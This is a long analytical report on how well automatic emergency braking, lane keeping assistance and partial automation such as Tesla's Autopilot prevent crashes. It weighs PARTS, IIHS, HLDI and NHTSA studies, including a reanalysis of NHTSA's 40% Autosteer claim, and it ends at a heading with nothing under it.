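The PARTS data show only whether a car had AEB when it left the factory, not whether the driver had since switched it off. Any cars with AEB switched off are counted as equipped, which also lowers the estimate.

Most of the benefit comes from automatic braking. In an earlier PARTS study reported by Carscoops, forward collision warning alone cut rear-end crashes by 16%, while a warning plus AEB cut them by 49%.

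### Where AEB works less well

AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes in the dark, on wet roads, on curves, at intersections and with older drivers. It was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. Effectiveness fell by about 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds the striking vehicle weighed. PARTS detected no difference in effectiveness for drivers whom the police recorded as distracted or drunk.

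PARTS returned to the question in August with *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which instead looks for conditions in which cars with AEB make up an unusually large share of the striking cars. Suppose two equally large groups of cars, one with AEB and one without, would each have 100 rear-end crashes on dry roads and 100 on snow if none of the cars had the system. If AEB prevents half of its group's crashes on dry roads, that group accounts for 50 of the remaining 150, or 33%. If it prevents only a fifth on snow, the group accounts for 80 of 180, or 44%. A high share therefore suggests that AEB is less effective in those conditions.

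The shares were high for older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. Poor grip is probably part of the problem on snow. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop on dry asphalt, but 67 metres if it can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, so braking that starts at the usual moment starts much too late. But PARTS does not call these results a measure of effectiveness. Half of the matched crashes in its 2025 study happened in Florida or Texas, where snow is rare.

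NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* also reports a weakness on the test track: in preliminary government tests, AEB in 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in low light. These results are compatible with the crash records, even though PARTS found AEB *less* effective on roads with low speed limits. The speed at which a car closes on the one ahead can differ from the speed limit, and many highway rear-end crashes happen in slow, dense traffic.

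The closing speed matters most when the vehicle ahead is stationary. In one of NHTSA's older tests, a car doing 45 mph comes up behind another doing 20 mph. It has to slow by only 25 mph to avoid a collision, and can start braking hard when the gap is about 8 metres. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 62 mph has to start braking about 48 metres away, six times as far. Success in the first situation is therefore weak evidence of success in the second. PARTS groups stopped, slowing and moving vehicles ahead together, so the result for stationary ones could be much weaker than its 49% average.

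### False braking

Engineers could prevent more of these crashes by making the software brake earlier, but this would also cause more false alarms, in which the car stops suddenly on an open road. When the gap is still 48 metres, the driver may be about to change lanes, or the vehicle ahead may be about to turn off. Software that brakes at that distance has to do so before it can detect either manoeuvre.

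The mileage study is reassuring about how carmakers have tuned AEB so far, because frequent false braking should have led to more struck cars, but it isn't decisive. Each of the nine carmakers supplied data for just two models, a small SUV and a pickup, from model years 2018 to 2023. False braking could also have caused some crashes while AEB's other effects, or more careful owners, prevented as many. The study also covers systems that carmakers tuned as they chose, before any rule required AEB to avoid collisions at highway speeds. NHTSA is now asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it still considers the question open.

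### Pedestrians and cyclists

The estimated benefit of pedestrian AEB is much smaller than that of ordinary AEB. PARTS found a 9% reduction (confidence interval 3% to 14%) in single-vehicle frontal crashes that injured a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone on a scooter or in a wheelchair. There were 4,168 such crashes among cars with pedestrian AEB and 12,883 among cars without it. Relative to the struck crashes in each group, these counts give a raw reduction of 26%, so adjusting for other differences removed about two-thirds of the apparent benefit. The 9% deserves less confidence than the 49% because it depends even more on the adjustments.

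Pedestrian crashes are harder to prevent than rear-end crashes because the pedestrian may still be on the pavement when the car has to start braking. A car at 72 km/h needs about 2.5 seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian walks about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The software must therefore predict who will step into the road, without stopping for everyone who stands at a kerb.

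Darkness makes it harder still for a camera to detect a person in time. PARTS found no sign that pedestrian AEB performed differently at night, even after accounting for automatic high beams, but it found no difference for any other condition either and warns that its sample may have been too small. The low-light problems in NHTSA's tests of 2025 models are therefore better evidence on this point. In the 2026 analysis, crashes with people aged 15 to 19 stood out among cars with pedestrian AEB, and PARTS has not yet established why.

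### Fewer injuries, but not half the deaths

PARTS repeated its analysis by injury severity in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025). It compared the rear-end crashes at each level of severity with the same full set of crashes in which the vehicle was struck. Comparing serious crashes only with other serious crashes would have been a mistake, because AEB can turn a serious crash into a minor one.

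| Rear-end crashes, by worst injury to anyone involved | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, including those without injury | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The benefit grows with injury severity at first, then shrinks for the worst crashes. Some growth would be expected, since a car that brakes too late to stop still hits at a lower speed. Perhaps many of the worst crashes happen at speeds where AEB can't slow the car enough, or involve the trucks and motorcycles that it handles poorly, but the data aren't enough to confirm either explanation. Among model years 2021–2023, the reduction was 58.5% for moderate or worse injuries and 44.3% for serious or fatal ones. Both reductions are larger than for the oldest cars, but PARTS could not rule out chance as the reason.

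A separate study by General Motors and the University of Michigan, covering more than 700,000 crashes of GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024, had a similar result. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a 57% reduction in injury crashes with AEB, presumably among the rear-end crashes AEB is meant to prevent, as in PARTS. GM and the university also take part in PARTS, so the two results are not fully independent.

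These are large effects on a type of crash that kills relatively few people. In PARTS's data, about 162,000 of the 7.7 million matched vehicles (2.1%) were in a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. Of these, 5,744 (about 3.5%) were the striking car in a two-vehicle rear-end crash. Preventing 42% of those rear-end crashes would reduce the total by about 1.5%. This rough estimate leaves out pile-ups and counts only one of the two cars in each rear-end crash. Even if the true share were twice as large, AEB would prevent only about 3% of serious and fatal crashes by stopping cars from hitting the one ahead.

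Pedestrian AEB could save about as many lives despite being much less effective, because the crashes are much deadlier. Pedestrians account for 18% of American road deaths, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. PARTS estimates that pedestrian AEB reduces serious or fatal pedestrian crashes by 10.0%. If that reduction applied to every pedestrian death, it would cut total road deaths by 1.8%, or about 740 of the 40,901 deaths in 2023. This is optimistic because PARTS had too few such crashes for a statistically significant result, and some pedestrians die in crashes with heavy trucks.

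The effect of AEB is far too small to account for the 73% fall in deaths implied by Tesla's 2018 estimate. But if Teslas did turn out to have a much lower death rate than comparable cars, critics could not attribute most of the difference to AEB. They would have to explain it by other active safety features, the strength of the car, the people who buy it, or partial automation.

### Do drivers take more risks?

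A common objection to safety equipment is that people respond to it by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. A driver who trusts AEB might follow more closely or look at a phone for longer, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Even if AEB makes drivers less careful, that has not cancelled its benefit in rear-end crashes. PARTS studied ordinary owners on ordinary roads, so the 49% reduction already reflects any change in how they drove because they had AEB. If drivers had gradually come to rely on the system, its effect should also have weakened between 2016 and 2023. PARTS detected no difference by year of crash, though its cautious test can miss small changes.

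It is harder to rule out that riskier driving causes crashes of other kinds. Cars with AEB were not struck from behind more often per mile, which is some evidence against it, because drivers who follow closely have to brake hard more often and should be hit from behind more. The fall in pedestrian crashes is weaker evidence, because some of the cars without pedestrian AEB in that comparison had ordinary AEB. PARTS did not analyse crashes while turning or crashes between more than two vehicles.

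Risk compensation would have to be very large to cancel out the gains from AEB. Suppose that in 30 of every 100 crashes the car runs into the vehicle ahead, and AEB prevents 15 of those. The other 70 crashes would have to become 85, a rise of 21%, to offset the benefit. That seems unlikely for a system that most people rarely feel working. Drivers have few chances to learn to depend on AEB, whereas they can see partial automation working every minute it is on, so the absence of strong compensation with AEB doesn't show how people behave with Autopilot.

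### The federal rule

Nearly every new car in the United States now has AEB, although the government does not yet require it. In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, persuaded 20 carmakers to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that the last of them had met the final goal, which covers heavier pickups and vans. The pledge sets a low standard for performance, however. A car qualifies if AEB cuts its speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car that hits the test target at 15 mph in the faster test can still pass.

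NHTSA set a far higher standard in 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that AEB must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The rule covers cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The lives saved would be under 1% of road deaths, but the estimate presumably includes only the improvement over the AEB that new cars already have.

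Carmakers objected at once. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified how the warnings should work and corrected an error in a test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but it refused the other requests for changes (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). John Bozzella, president of the industry's main trade group, predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive without really making them safer. His group sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new Trump administration reviewed the rule.

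On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031 to comply, instead of September 2029. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially odd because the same government is hurrying to approve self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change.

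If NHTSA's estimate is right, delaying the whole benefit by two years would eventually result in up to 720 more deaths. The real figure should be lower, because some carmakers will meet the standard early and cars with less capable AEB will remain on sale in the meantime. The carmakers' best argument is that a system required to avoid every collision at 62 mph before it can tell real dangers from harmless ones might brake falsely so often that annoyed drivers switch it off.

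### What carries over to Tesla

None of the PARTS effectiveness studies includes a Tesla. The nine carmakers that supplied data were Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Stellantis, Subaru and Toyota. NHTSA now lists Tesla among the participants, but contributions vary by study, and the August 2026 analysis still used data from the same nine carmakers.

Tesla's membership in PARTS may not produce a figure for Tesla. PARTS publishes only pooled results, and it requires models from at least three carmakers in each vehicle class so that nobody can identify one company's performance. The method would also be hard to apply to Tesla's data alone, because it compares similar cars with and without AEB, and Tesla has fitted the feature as standard for over a decade. Researchers would have to compare Teslas with other makes, and differences between the cars and their buyers would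 again confound the results.

Still, AEB probably prevents some crashes in Teslas, as it does in nine other companies' cars. CollisionWeek (2026) reported in May that the 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver assistance tests, which include pedestrian AEB. Such tests have some bearing on real crashes, since PARTS found AEB less effective in models that had failed NHTSA's earlier tests. However, AEB is less effective in heavier cars, and Teslas are heavy for their size. Teslas also rely on cameras alone, so results from cars that combine cameras with radar may not apply exactly, especially at night. A reasonable guess is that AEB reduces rear-end crashes in Teslas by somewhere around half.

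Even so, AEB matters for judging Autopilot. If AEB prevents 15 of every 100 crashes, a Tesla would have 15% fewer crashes than an older car without AEB, even if Autopilot contributed nothing.

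## Lane keeping and other active safety features in crash records

AEB responds to obstacles ahead, but many of the deadliest crashes begin when a car leaves its lane. Carmakers sell three features that might prevent these crashes. Lane departure warning alerts the driver with a sound, light or vibration as the car nears or crosses a lane marking, but does not steer. Lane keeping assistance steers only when the car drifts. Lane centering, which is part of Autopilot, steers continuously.

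### Small reductions in run-off-road crashes

PARTS studied crashes in which a single car ran off the road, using the same method as for AEB. It left out head-on and sideswipe crashes because police reports don't reliably show which car left its lane. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, describes the partnership's first results, from 2022. The table shows them beside the 2025 results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

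| Equipment on the car | Reduction, 2022 study | Reduction, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning only | 3% (−2% to 8%) | 2% (−1% to 5%) |
| Warning and lane keeping assistance | 8% (5% to 12%) | 5% (3% to 8%) |
| Warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centering | 9% (4% to 14%) | 4% (1% to 8%) |

Warnings alone had no detectable effect, and lane keeping assistance had a small one. The 2025 figures are lower, but the intervals overlap. The later study also added pickups and two more carmakers, dropped Nissan, and corrected for the generally lower crash rates of new cars, so the lower figures don't show that the features got worse.

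Lane centering seems to add nothing, but the last row is a poor test of it because PARTS doesn't know whether the cars with lane centering were using it when they crashed. The benefit for these cars was smallest on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where drivers have the most opportunity to use lane centering. PARTS calls its speed-limit results "unintuitive" and does not explain them.

The 5% reduction for lane keeping assistance is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Cars with the feature had 31,408 run-off-road crashes and were struck from behind 202,283 times, a ratio of 0.155. Cars with none of the three features had 133,761 run-off-road crashes and were struck from behind 586,899 times, a ratio of 0.228. The raw reduction is 32%, and adjusting for differences between the drivers, roads and cars removed about five-sixths of it. For AEB, the adjustments removed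 only nine of the 58 percentage points. A slightly different set of adjustments could change the lane keeping result considerably, and Aukema and colleagues warn that their model is more sensitive to the choice of adjustments for run-off-road crashes than for rear-end ones.

Older studies found larger effects. A 2022 University of Michigan study found a reduction of 8% for warnings and 17% with lane keeping assistance added, while Impact Research found 9% for the combination in 2021. IIHS found 11% for warnings alone in 2018, counting head-on and sideswipe crashes as well. *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview by Mueller, reports that a Swedish study by Sternlund and colleagues (2017) also found fewer crashes with lane departure warning.

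The results for warnings alone now apply mostly to older cars, since few new cars warn without also being able to steer. Mueller adds that lane departure warning has not lowered insurance claim rates. This is consistent with the police data, because insurers also pay for many minor collisions unrelated to lane departure.

### How many drivers switch the features off

Lane systems are often off, which limits how many crashes they can prevent. IIHS researchers who looked at cars brought in for service in 2016 found lane systems on in 51% of them, compared with 93% for front crash prevention. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, in *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, found a similar gap in the data recorders of 150 Hondas that crashed between 2017 and 2021. AEB was on in 149 of them, and lane keeping assistance was on in 73.

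Drivers have more reason to switch off lane alerts than AEB, because AEB rarely acts, while a lane alert can sound whenever someone changes lanes without signalling. In IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, researcher Ian Reagan says beeps seem to annoy people more than vibrations do. Most cars in the 2016 survey also let drivers turn the lane system off with one button press. On the Volvo XC90, where drivers had to go through a menu, 86% left it on.

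Carmakers have since changed their designs, and more drivers now leave the systems on. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked 2,384 cars at dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023 and found some form of lane system on in 87%. Of the cars that could steer themselves back into the lane, 76% had that function on and another 11% had only the warning on.

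The 87% figure is probably too high for cars in the US in general, because Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners rarely switch the system off, made up about two-thirds of the sample. The rate ranged from 56% to 99% across makes, and only 35% of the Fords had the steering function on. The survey included no Teslas.

Because PARTS includes cars with the feature off, its 5% is an average over drivers who use lane keeping assistance and drivers who don't. If the two groups otherwise drive alike:

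measured reduction = share of cars with the feature on × reduction when it is on

If half of drivers leave the feature on, a measured 5% reduction implies a 10% reduction when it is on, or 6.6% if 76% leave it on. The true figure could be higher, because drivers who often drift get the most alerts and may be the most likely to switch the feature off. But even the top of the confidence interval, 8%, would imply only a 16% reduction if half of drivers left it on, far below the 49% for AEB.

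If drivers switching the feature off were the main problem, its benefit should also have grown as more of them left it on. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, predicted such growth. But PARTS, whose crash data end in 2023, detected no difference in benefit between model years 2015–2019 and 2020–2023.

### Missing markings, skids and sleeping drivers

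Even when it is on, lane keeping assistance usually needs a minimum speed and a lane marking or road edge that the camera can detect. PARTS has no data on markings, so it can't show how often their absence mattered. *Real-World Analysis of Fatal Run-Out-of-Lane Crashes*, by Wiacek, Fikentscher and colleagues, used better information on a small sample of 72 fatal crashes from 2005 to 2007 that investigators had examined at the scene, in most cases within minutes.

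The driver drifted out of the lane in 43 of these crashes. The road had markings on both sides in 38 of the 43 and no markings in two, and it was wet in four. Missing markings therefore explain few of these deaths, though worn paint or snow may matter more in other crashes.

Loss of control, which accounted for 24 of the 72 crashes, is a bigger limitation because a gentle steering correction does little for a car that is already skidding. Speeding makes such crashes more likely, because a car that enters a bend too fast may not have enough grip to follow it. Another 26 drivers drifted out of their lanes on curves, where the reviewers thought a system would have to steer harder than on a straight road. Carmakers have reason to limit steering force, since a system that misreads the road and steers hard could cause a crash.

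Many drivers who drift out of their lane can't take over after lane keeping assistance steers them back. The review cites an IIHS analysis in which 34% of drifting drivers were asleep or otherwise incapacitated. In crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the share was 42%, and a further 14% were drunk, ill or otherwise physically impaired. AEB can end the danger by stopping the car, but after a lane keeping correction the driver has to continue driving. Unless the correction wakes a sleeping driver, the car may soon drift out again.

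A rough calculation puts these obstacles together. Of 100 fatal crashes in which a car leaves its lane, about 60 begin with a drift, going by the 43 out of 72. If 42% of those drivers are asleep or incapacitated, about 35 crashes remain in which the driver could respond. If half the cars have the feature off, that leaves about 17. Lane keeping assistance could then prevent at most 17% of the crashes, even if it worked every time it had a chance. Full use would double that to 35%, still less than AEB achieves in rear-end crashes. (The limit is not strict, because some sleepers would wake.)

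Lane centering might do better here because it keeps steering after each correction. If a driver falls asleep with Autosteer on, the car can keep following the lane while the driver monitoring sounds alerts. This is a good reason to expect partial automation to prevent some crashes that lane keeping assistance can't. The benefit depends on the driver having already turned the system on, and on the system not making drowsiness or inattention more common.

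### Blind spots and the wrong pedal

The evidence for blind spot warning is more consistent than the evidence for lane departure warning. Mueller cites a 2018 IIHS study showing that it cuts lane-change crashes by 14%, and reports that it also lowers insurance claims for injuries and for damage to other vehicles. Drivers also tolerate it well, and the 2016 survey found it switched on in almost every car that had it. Tesla's Blind Spot Monitoring does the same job, but Mueller gives no separate figure for Tesla, so the 14% is only a guide to its effect.

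There is much less evidence for features that protect against pressing the wrong pedal, such as Tesla's Obstacle-Aware Acceleration. PARTS did not study this kind of feature, and Mueller does not list it among those with proven crash reductions. For now, the claim that it helps is based on Tesla's description of what it does.

Cutting power when something is in the way is sensible because it covers a case that automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not. Hard acceleration overrides AEB in a Tesla, so a driver who stamps on the accelerator instead of the brake cancels AEB just when it might help.

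Crash records are a poor way to check how often the feature works. Many of these mistakes happen while parking, and NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) explains that the national data on fatal crashes leave out those on private property, including some parking lots and driveways. Tesla could publish how often its cars cut power, but that wouldn't equal the number of crashes prevented, since some drivers would have braked in time and some of the detected obstacles wouldn't have been real.

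### Fewer crashes but far more deaths

Lane keeping assistance prevents a much smaller share of its target crashes than AEB does, but the crashes it targets kill far more people. In *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, Wang (2019) counted the American crashes that each group of features is meant to address, using yearly averages for 2011 to 2015.

| Type of crash | Crashes per year | Share of all crashes | Deaths per year | Share of all deaths |
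|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,703,541 | 29.4% | 1,275 | 3.8% |
| Lane departure | 1,126,397 | 19.4% | 14,844 | 44.3% |
| Blind spot or lane change | 503,070 | 8.7% | 542 | 1.6% |

A lane departure crash was about 18 times as deadly as a rear-end crash. AEB's 42% reduction in serious and fatal rear-end crashes would have saved about 540 of the 1,275 lives. A reduction of only 5% in lane departure deaths would have saved about 740. Blind spot warning, at 14%, would have saved about 75.

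The problem has not shrunk since, and in 2024 NHTSA counted 18,348 deaths in roadway departure crashes, or 47% of the 39,254 people killed on American roads. Five per cent of those roadway departure deaths is about 920 lives a year, with a range of 550 to 1,470 for the confidence interval of 3% to 8%. This estimate compares a country where every car has lane keeping assistance with one where none does. Many cars already have it, so the current death toll reflects part of the gain.

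The estimate also assumes that a result for single-car crashes of all severities applies to fatal crashes, including head-on collisions. For serious and fatal run-off-road crashes alone, Aukema and colleagues estimated larger reductions, 13% with lane keeping assistance and 16% with lane centering as well, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect. A 13% reduction would save nearly 2,400 lives.

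IIHS uses a narrower definition, under which lane systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. Applying PARTS's 5% average to that smaller group would understate the benefit, because the average includes many crashes that the feature could not have prevented.

If every car had these features, together they would prevent roughly 17% of police-reported crashes, mostly through AEB. They would prevent only about 6% of deaths: a little over 2% from lane keeping assistance, just under 2% each from ordinary and pedestrian AEB, and a small remainder from blind spot warning. A comparison of all crashes will therefore mostly measure the effect of AEB, while a comparison of deaths will depend at least as much on lane keeping.

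## Cars with and without partial automation compared

To isolate what partial automation adds to active safety features, researchers have to compare cars that have both with cars that have only the safety features, or compare the same cars before and after they got the automation.

The best-known comparison favours Tesla. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation into the fatal Autopilot crash of May 2016. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), states that the crash rate of Teslas "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Musk repeated the sentence on Twitter the same day.

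### The 40% fall and the missing miles

Tesla had given NHTSA mileage and airbag data for 43,781 Model S and Model X cars. Many of them were on the road before Tesla released Autosteer, so NHTSA could compare the cars with themselves. It added up the airbag deployments and miles on each side of the installation:

| | Airbag deployments | Miles | Deployments per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 86 | 64.8 million | 1.33 |
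| After Autosteer | 192 | 235.9 million | 0.81 |

The crash rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81. Comparing the same cars before and after installation is sensible because the car's strength and usually its owner stay the same. But the 0.81 figure covers all driving after installation, including miles with Autosteer off. If owners used Autosteer for a third of their miles, and crashes were spread evenly across all miles, preventing every crash while it was on would have cut the total by only a third, less than the 39% fall.

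NHTSA published the two rates without the counts used to calculate them. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017, sued when it got no answer, and received the data in November 2018. The firm's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows that much of the mileage was missing.

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. For many cars, Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it. If those readings were 5,000 and 12,000 miles, the car drove some of the 7,000 miles in between before Autosteer was installed and the rest afterward, but NHTSA counted them in neither period. It still counted the airbag deployments, and leaving miles out of the denominator makes a crash rate too high.

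The size of the problem depended on what Tesla had recorded:

| Mileage readings available | Cars | Before: deployments and miles | After: deployments and miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Readings before and after, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
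| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

Another 135 cars had other gaps in their records. In the bottom two rows, 18 airbags deployed before Autosteer in cars that had supposedly driven no miles. Leaving out those 18 deployments lowers the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and shrinks the fall from 39% to 23%.

The cars with a gap between readings matter even more because they have about 59 million uncounted miles, 2.6 times the mileage NHTSA credited to them before Autosteer. The crash rate of these cars still fell by about 30% if half of those miles came before installation, but it rose if more than about 70% did. Nobody outside Tesla knows the share, though Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the missing miles were concentrated in cars with very little recorded mileage before installation, which suggests that NHTSA undercounted the earlier miles more than the later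 ones.

Only the 5,714 cars in the top row have complete mileage. Their rate *rose* 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

The data do not justify replacing "Autosteer cut crashes by 40%" with "Autosteer raised crashes by 59%". With only 32 and 64 airbag deployments, a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 4% to 143%. The comparison is also biased against Autosteer, because the data leave out cars wrecked before Autosteer arrived, which makes the "before" rate too low. Of the 86 cars whose airbags deployed before Autosteer, 83 were driven further miles after it arrived, a remarkably high number for crashes that serious. The firm's own statistical model also gave the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag deployment, and the firm declined to vouch for the data.

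Even perfect mileage data would not have isolated Autosteer's effect on the crash rate. Tesla switched on AEB and forward collision warning before Autosteer, but some of the "before" miles predate those features too, so they would account for part of any fall in crashes. NHTSA could have checked this against Teslas of the same age whose owners never bought the Autopilot package, but it didn't ask Tesla for data on those cars.

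By May 2018 NHTSA had called its own assessment "cursory". When the reanalysis came out, the agency told Autocar it was reviewing the report "with interest". The 40% figure is not evidence that Autosteer prevents crashes.

### What insurers paid for

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studies insurance claims. The most relevant here are collision claims, which pay for damage to the insured driver's own car, and property damage liability claims, which pay for damage that driver does to other people's vehicles and property. AEB should mainly reduce liability claims, since a driver who runs into the car ahead is usually liable for the damage.

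HLDI's study of early Model S cars provides clearer evidence for the active safety features than for Autopilot. According to Electrek (2018), cars with the combined features had 11% fewer property damage claims and 21% fewer claims for injuries to other people than older cars without them. After Autopilot arrived, collision claims fell by a further 13%, but no other kind of claim changed significantly. That pattern would fit lane centering fairly well, since a car that runs off the road often damages only itself. But software updates in that period also added side-collision avoidance, and HLDI could not separate its effect from Autopilot's.

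The Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, allowed a cleaner test because Nissan sold it with AEB alone, with adaptive cruise control as well, or with ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centering. Researchers could compare similar cars on the road at the same time. HLDI reported in *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) that ProPILOT was associated with 12% fewer property damage claims and 43% fewer claims for injuries to others, after accounting for the other features. HLDI called this early evidence that the system was preventing crashes, but warned that it might be premature to credit lane centering.

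Cars with ProPILOT made up only 2% of HLDI's sample, just under 9,000 insured vehicle years (a vehicle year is one car insured for one year). Only one of the five types of claim HLDI examined showed a statistically significant reduction. If ProPILOT had no effect and the five results were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time. HLDI's Matt Moore said the study was "too small for us to be very confident in the numbers", InsuranceNewsNet reported.

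When HLDI repeated the work in 2021 with another model year, the benefit disappeared. Rogues with AEB had 8% fewer property damage claims than Rogues without it, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT reduced them further.

### BMW and the credit for cruise control

HLDI had much more data on BMWs and Minis, about 8 million insured vehicle years. Its *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compares cars that had one of three packages with cars that had none of the packages' features. The table gives the changes in claims, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

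| Package | Collision claims | Property damage claims |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and AEB | −7.0% (−8.9 to −5.1) | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | −6.7% (−13.6 to 0.7) | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) |
| The same plus lane centering | −8.6% (−11.2 to −5.9) | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) |

Adaptive cruise control appears to double the reduction in property damage claims, while lane centering appears to add almost nothing. A carmaker could reasonably object that adaptive cruise control is one of the two parts of partial automation, so these figures show that partial automation works.

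But IIHS later found that the BMWs with cruise control also had better AEB. On some models, AEB worked only up to 35 mph unless the buyer also chose adaptive cruise control, which came with a version of AEB that combined a camera with radar and worked at any speed. The extra reduction could have come from the cruise control or the better AEB. In the Rogue, where AEB was the same with and without ProPILOT, cruise control brought no extra reduction.

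The comparison between the last two rows does not have this flaw, because both packages included the better AEB, but it is imprecise because few buyers chose cruise control without lane centering. These cars accounted for around 30,000 vehicle years in HLDI's first BMW study, according to Insurance-Canada.ca (2020). If the two estimates are treated as independent, adding lane centering could do anything from reducing property damage claims by 15% to increasing them by 16%.

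A realistic benefit would be hard to detect even in the best insurance study. Insurers' records don't show what kind of crash led to a claim or on what road it happened, and many claims come from car parks and slow traffic. In 2021, only 6% of American police-reported crashes were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate highways, the type these systems might prevent. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and AEB and lane keeping assistance already prevent some of those. It is therefore hard to believe that ProPILOT caused the 43% fall in injury claims from 2019.

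### The same cars on the highway

In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino, a senior researcher at IIHS, examined whether the irrelevant claims had hidden a benefit. She studied the same Nissans and BMWs but used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She included only rear-end crashes in which the car struck the one ahead, and crashes in which it left its lane unintentionally. She then looked at limited-access roads, such as interstates and freeways, where drivers use partial automation most.

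She used odometer readings to find the average mileage of cars with each combination of equipment, so she could calculate crashes per mile. Her statistical model adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

Rogues with ProPILOT had a 26% lower rear-end crash rate on limited-access roads than Rogues with AEB alone, and a 25% lower lane departure rate than Rogues with lane keeping assistance alone. Both results were borderline statistically significant. Cicchino could have published these results alone as the best evidence yet that partial automation saves lives, but she investigated further.

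She then ran the same comparison on ordinary roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT there, and below 37 mph its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system were responsible for the lower crash rates, the advantage should have mostly vanished. It grew instead:

| Rate ratio for Rogues with ProPILOT (95% confidence interval) | Limited-access roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
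|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, compared with AEB alone | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Lane departure crashes, compared with lane keeping assistance alone | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

Cars with ProPILOT crashed 43% less often on slow roads, where drivers hardly use the system, and 26% less often on the highway. Because the system can't prevent a crash while it is off, something else must explain most of the difference on slow roads. Perhaps people who paid extra for ProPILOT were more careful, or drove at quieter times. Whatever the cause, it probably also affects the same cars and drivers on the highway, so the 26% reduction there is not evidence that the system prevents crashes.

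Cicchino identified headlights as one likely cause of the gap. Rogues of that generation came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a better package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. Consistent with this explanation, the gap in lane departure crashes on limited-access roads was largest in the dark, at 43%. But headlights can't explain the whole gap. IIHS (2024) estimates that better-rated headlights prevent about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night, and they should matter less in rear-end crashes, where the car ahead has its tail lights on.

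For the BMWs, Cicchino examined only lane departure crashes, because the differences in AEB ruled out a fair comparison of rear-end crashes. Cars with lane centering had 0.89 times the crash rate of cars with lane keeping assistance alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.17).

### How far to trust the low-speed check

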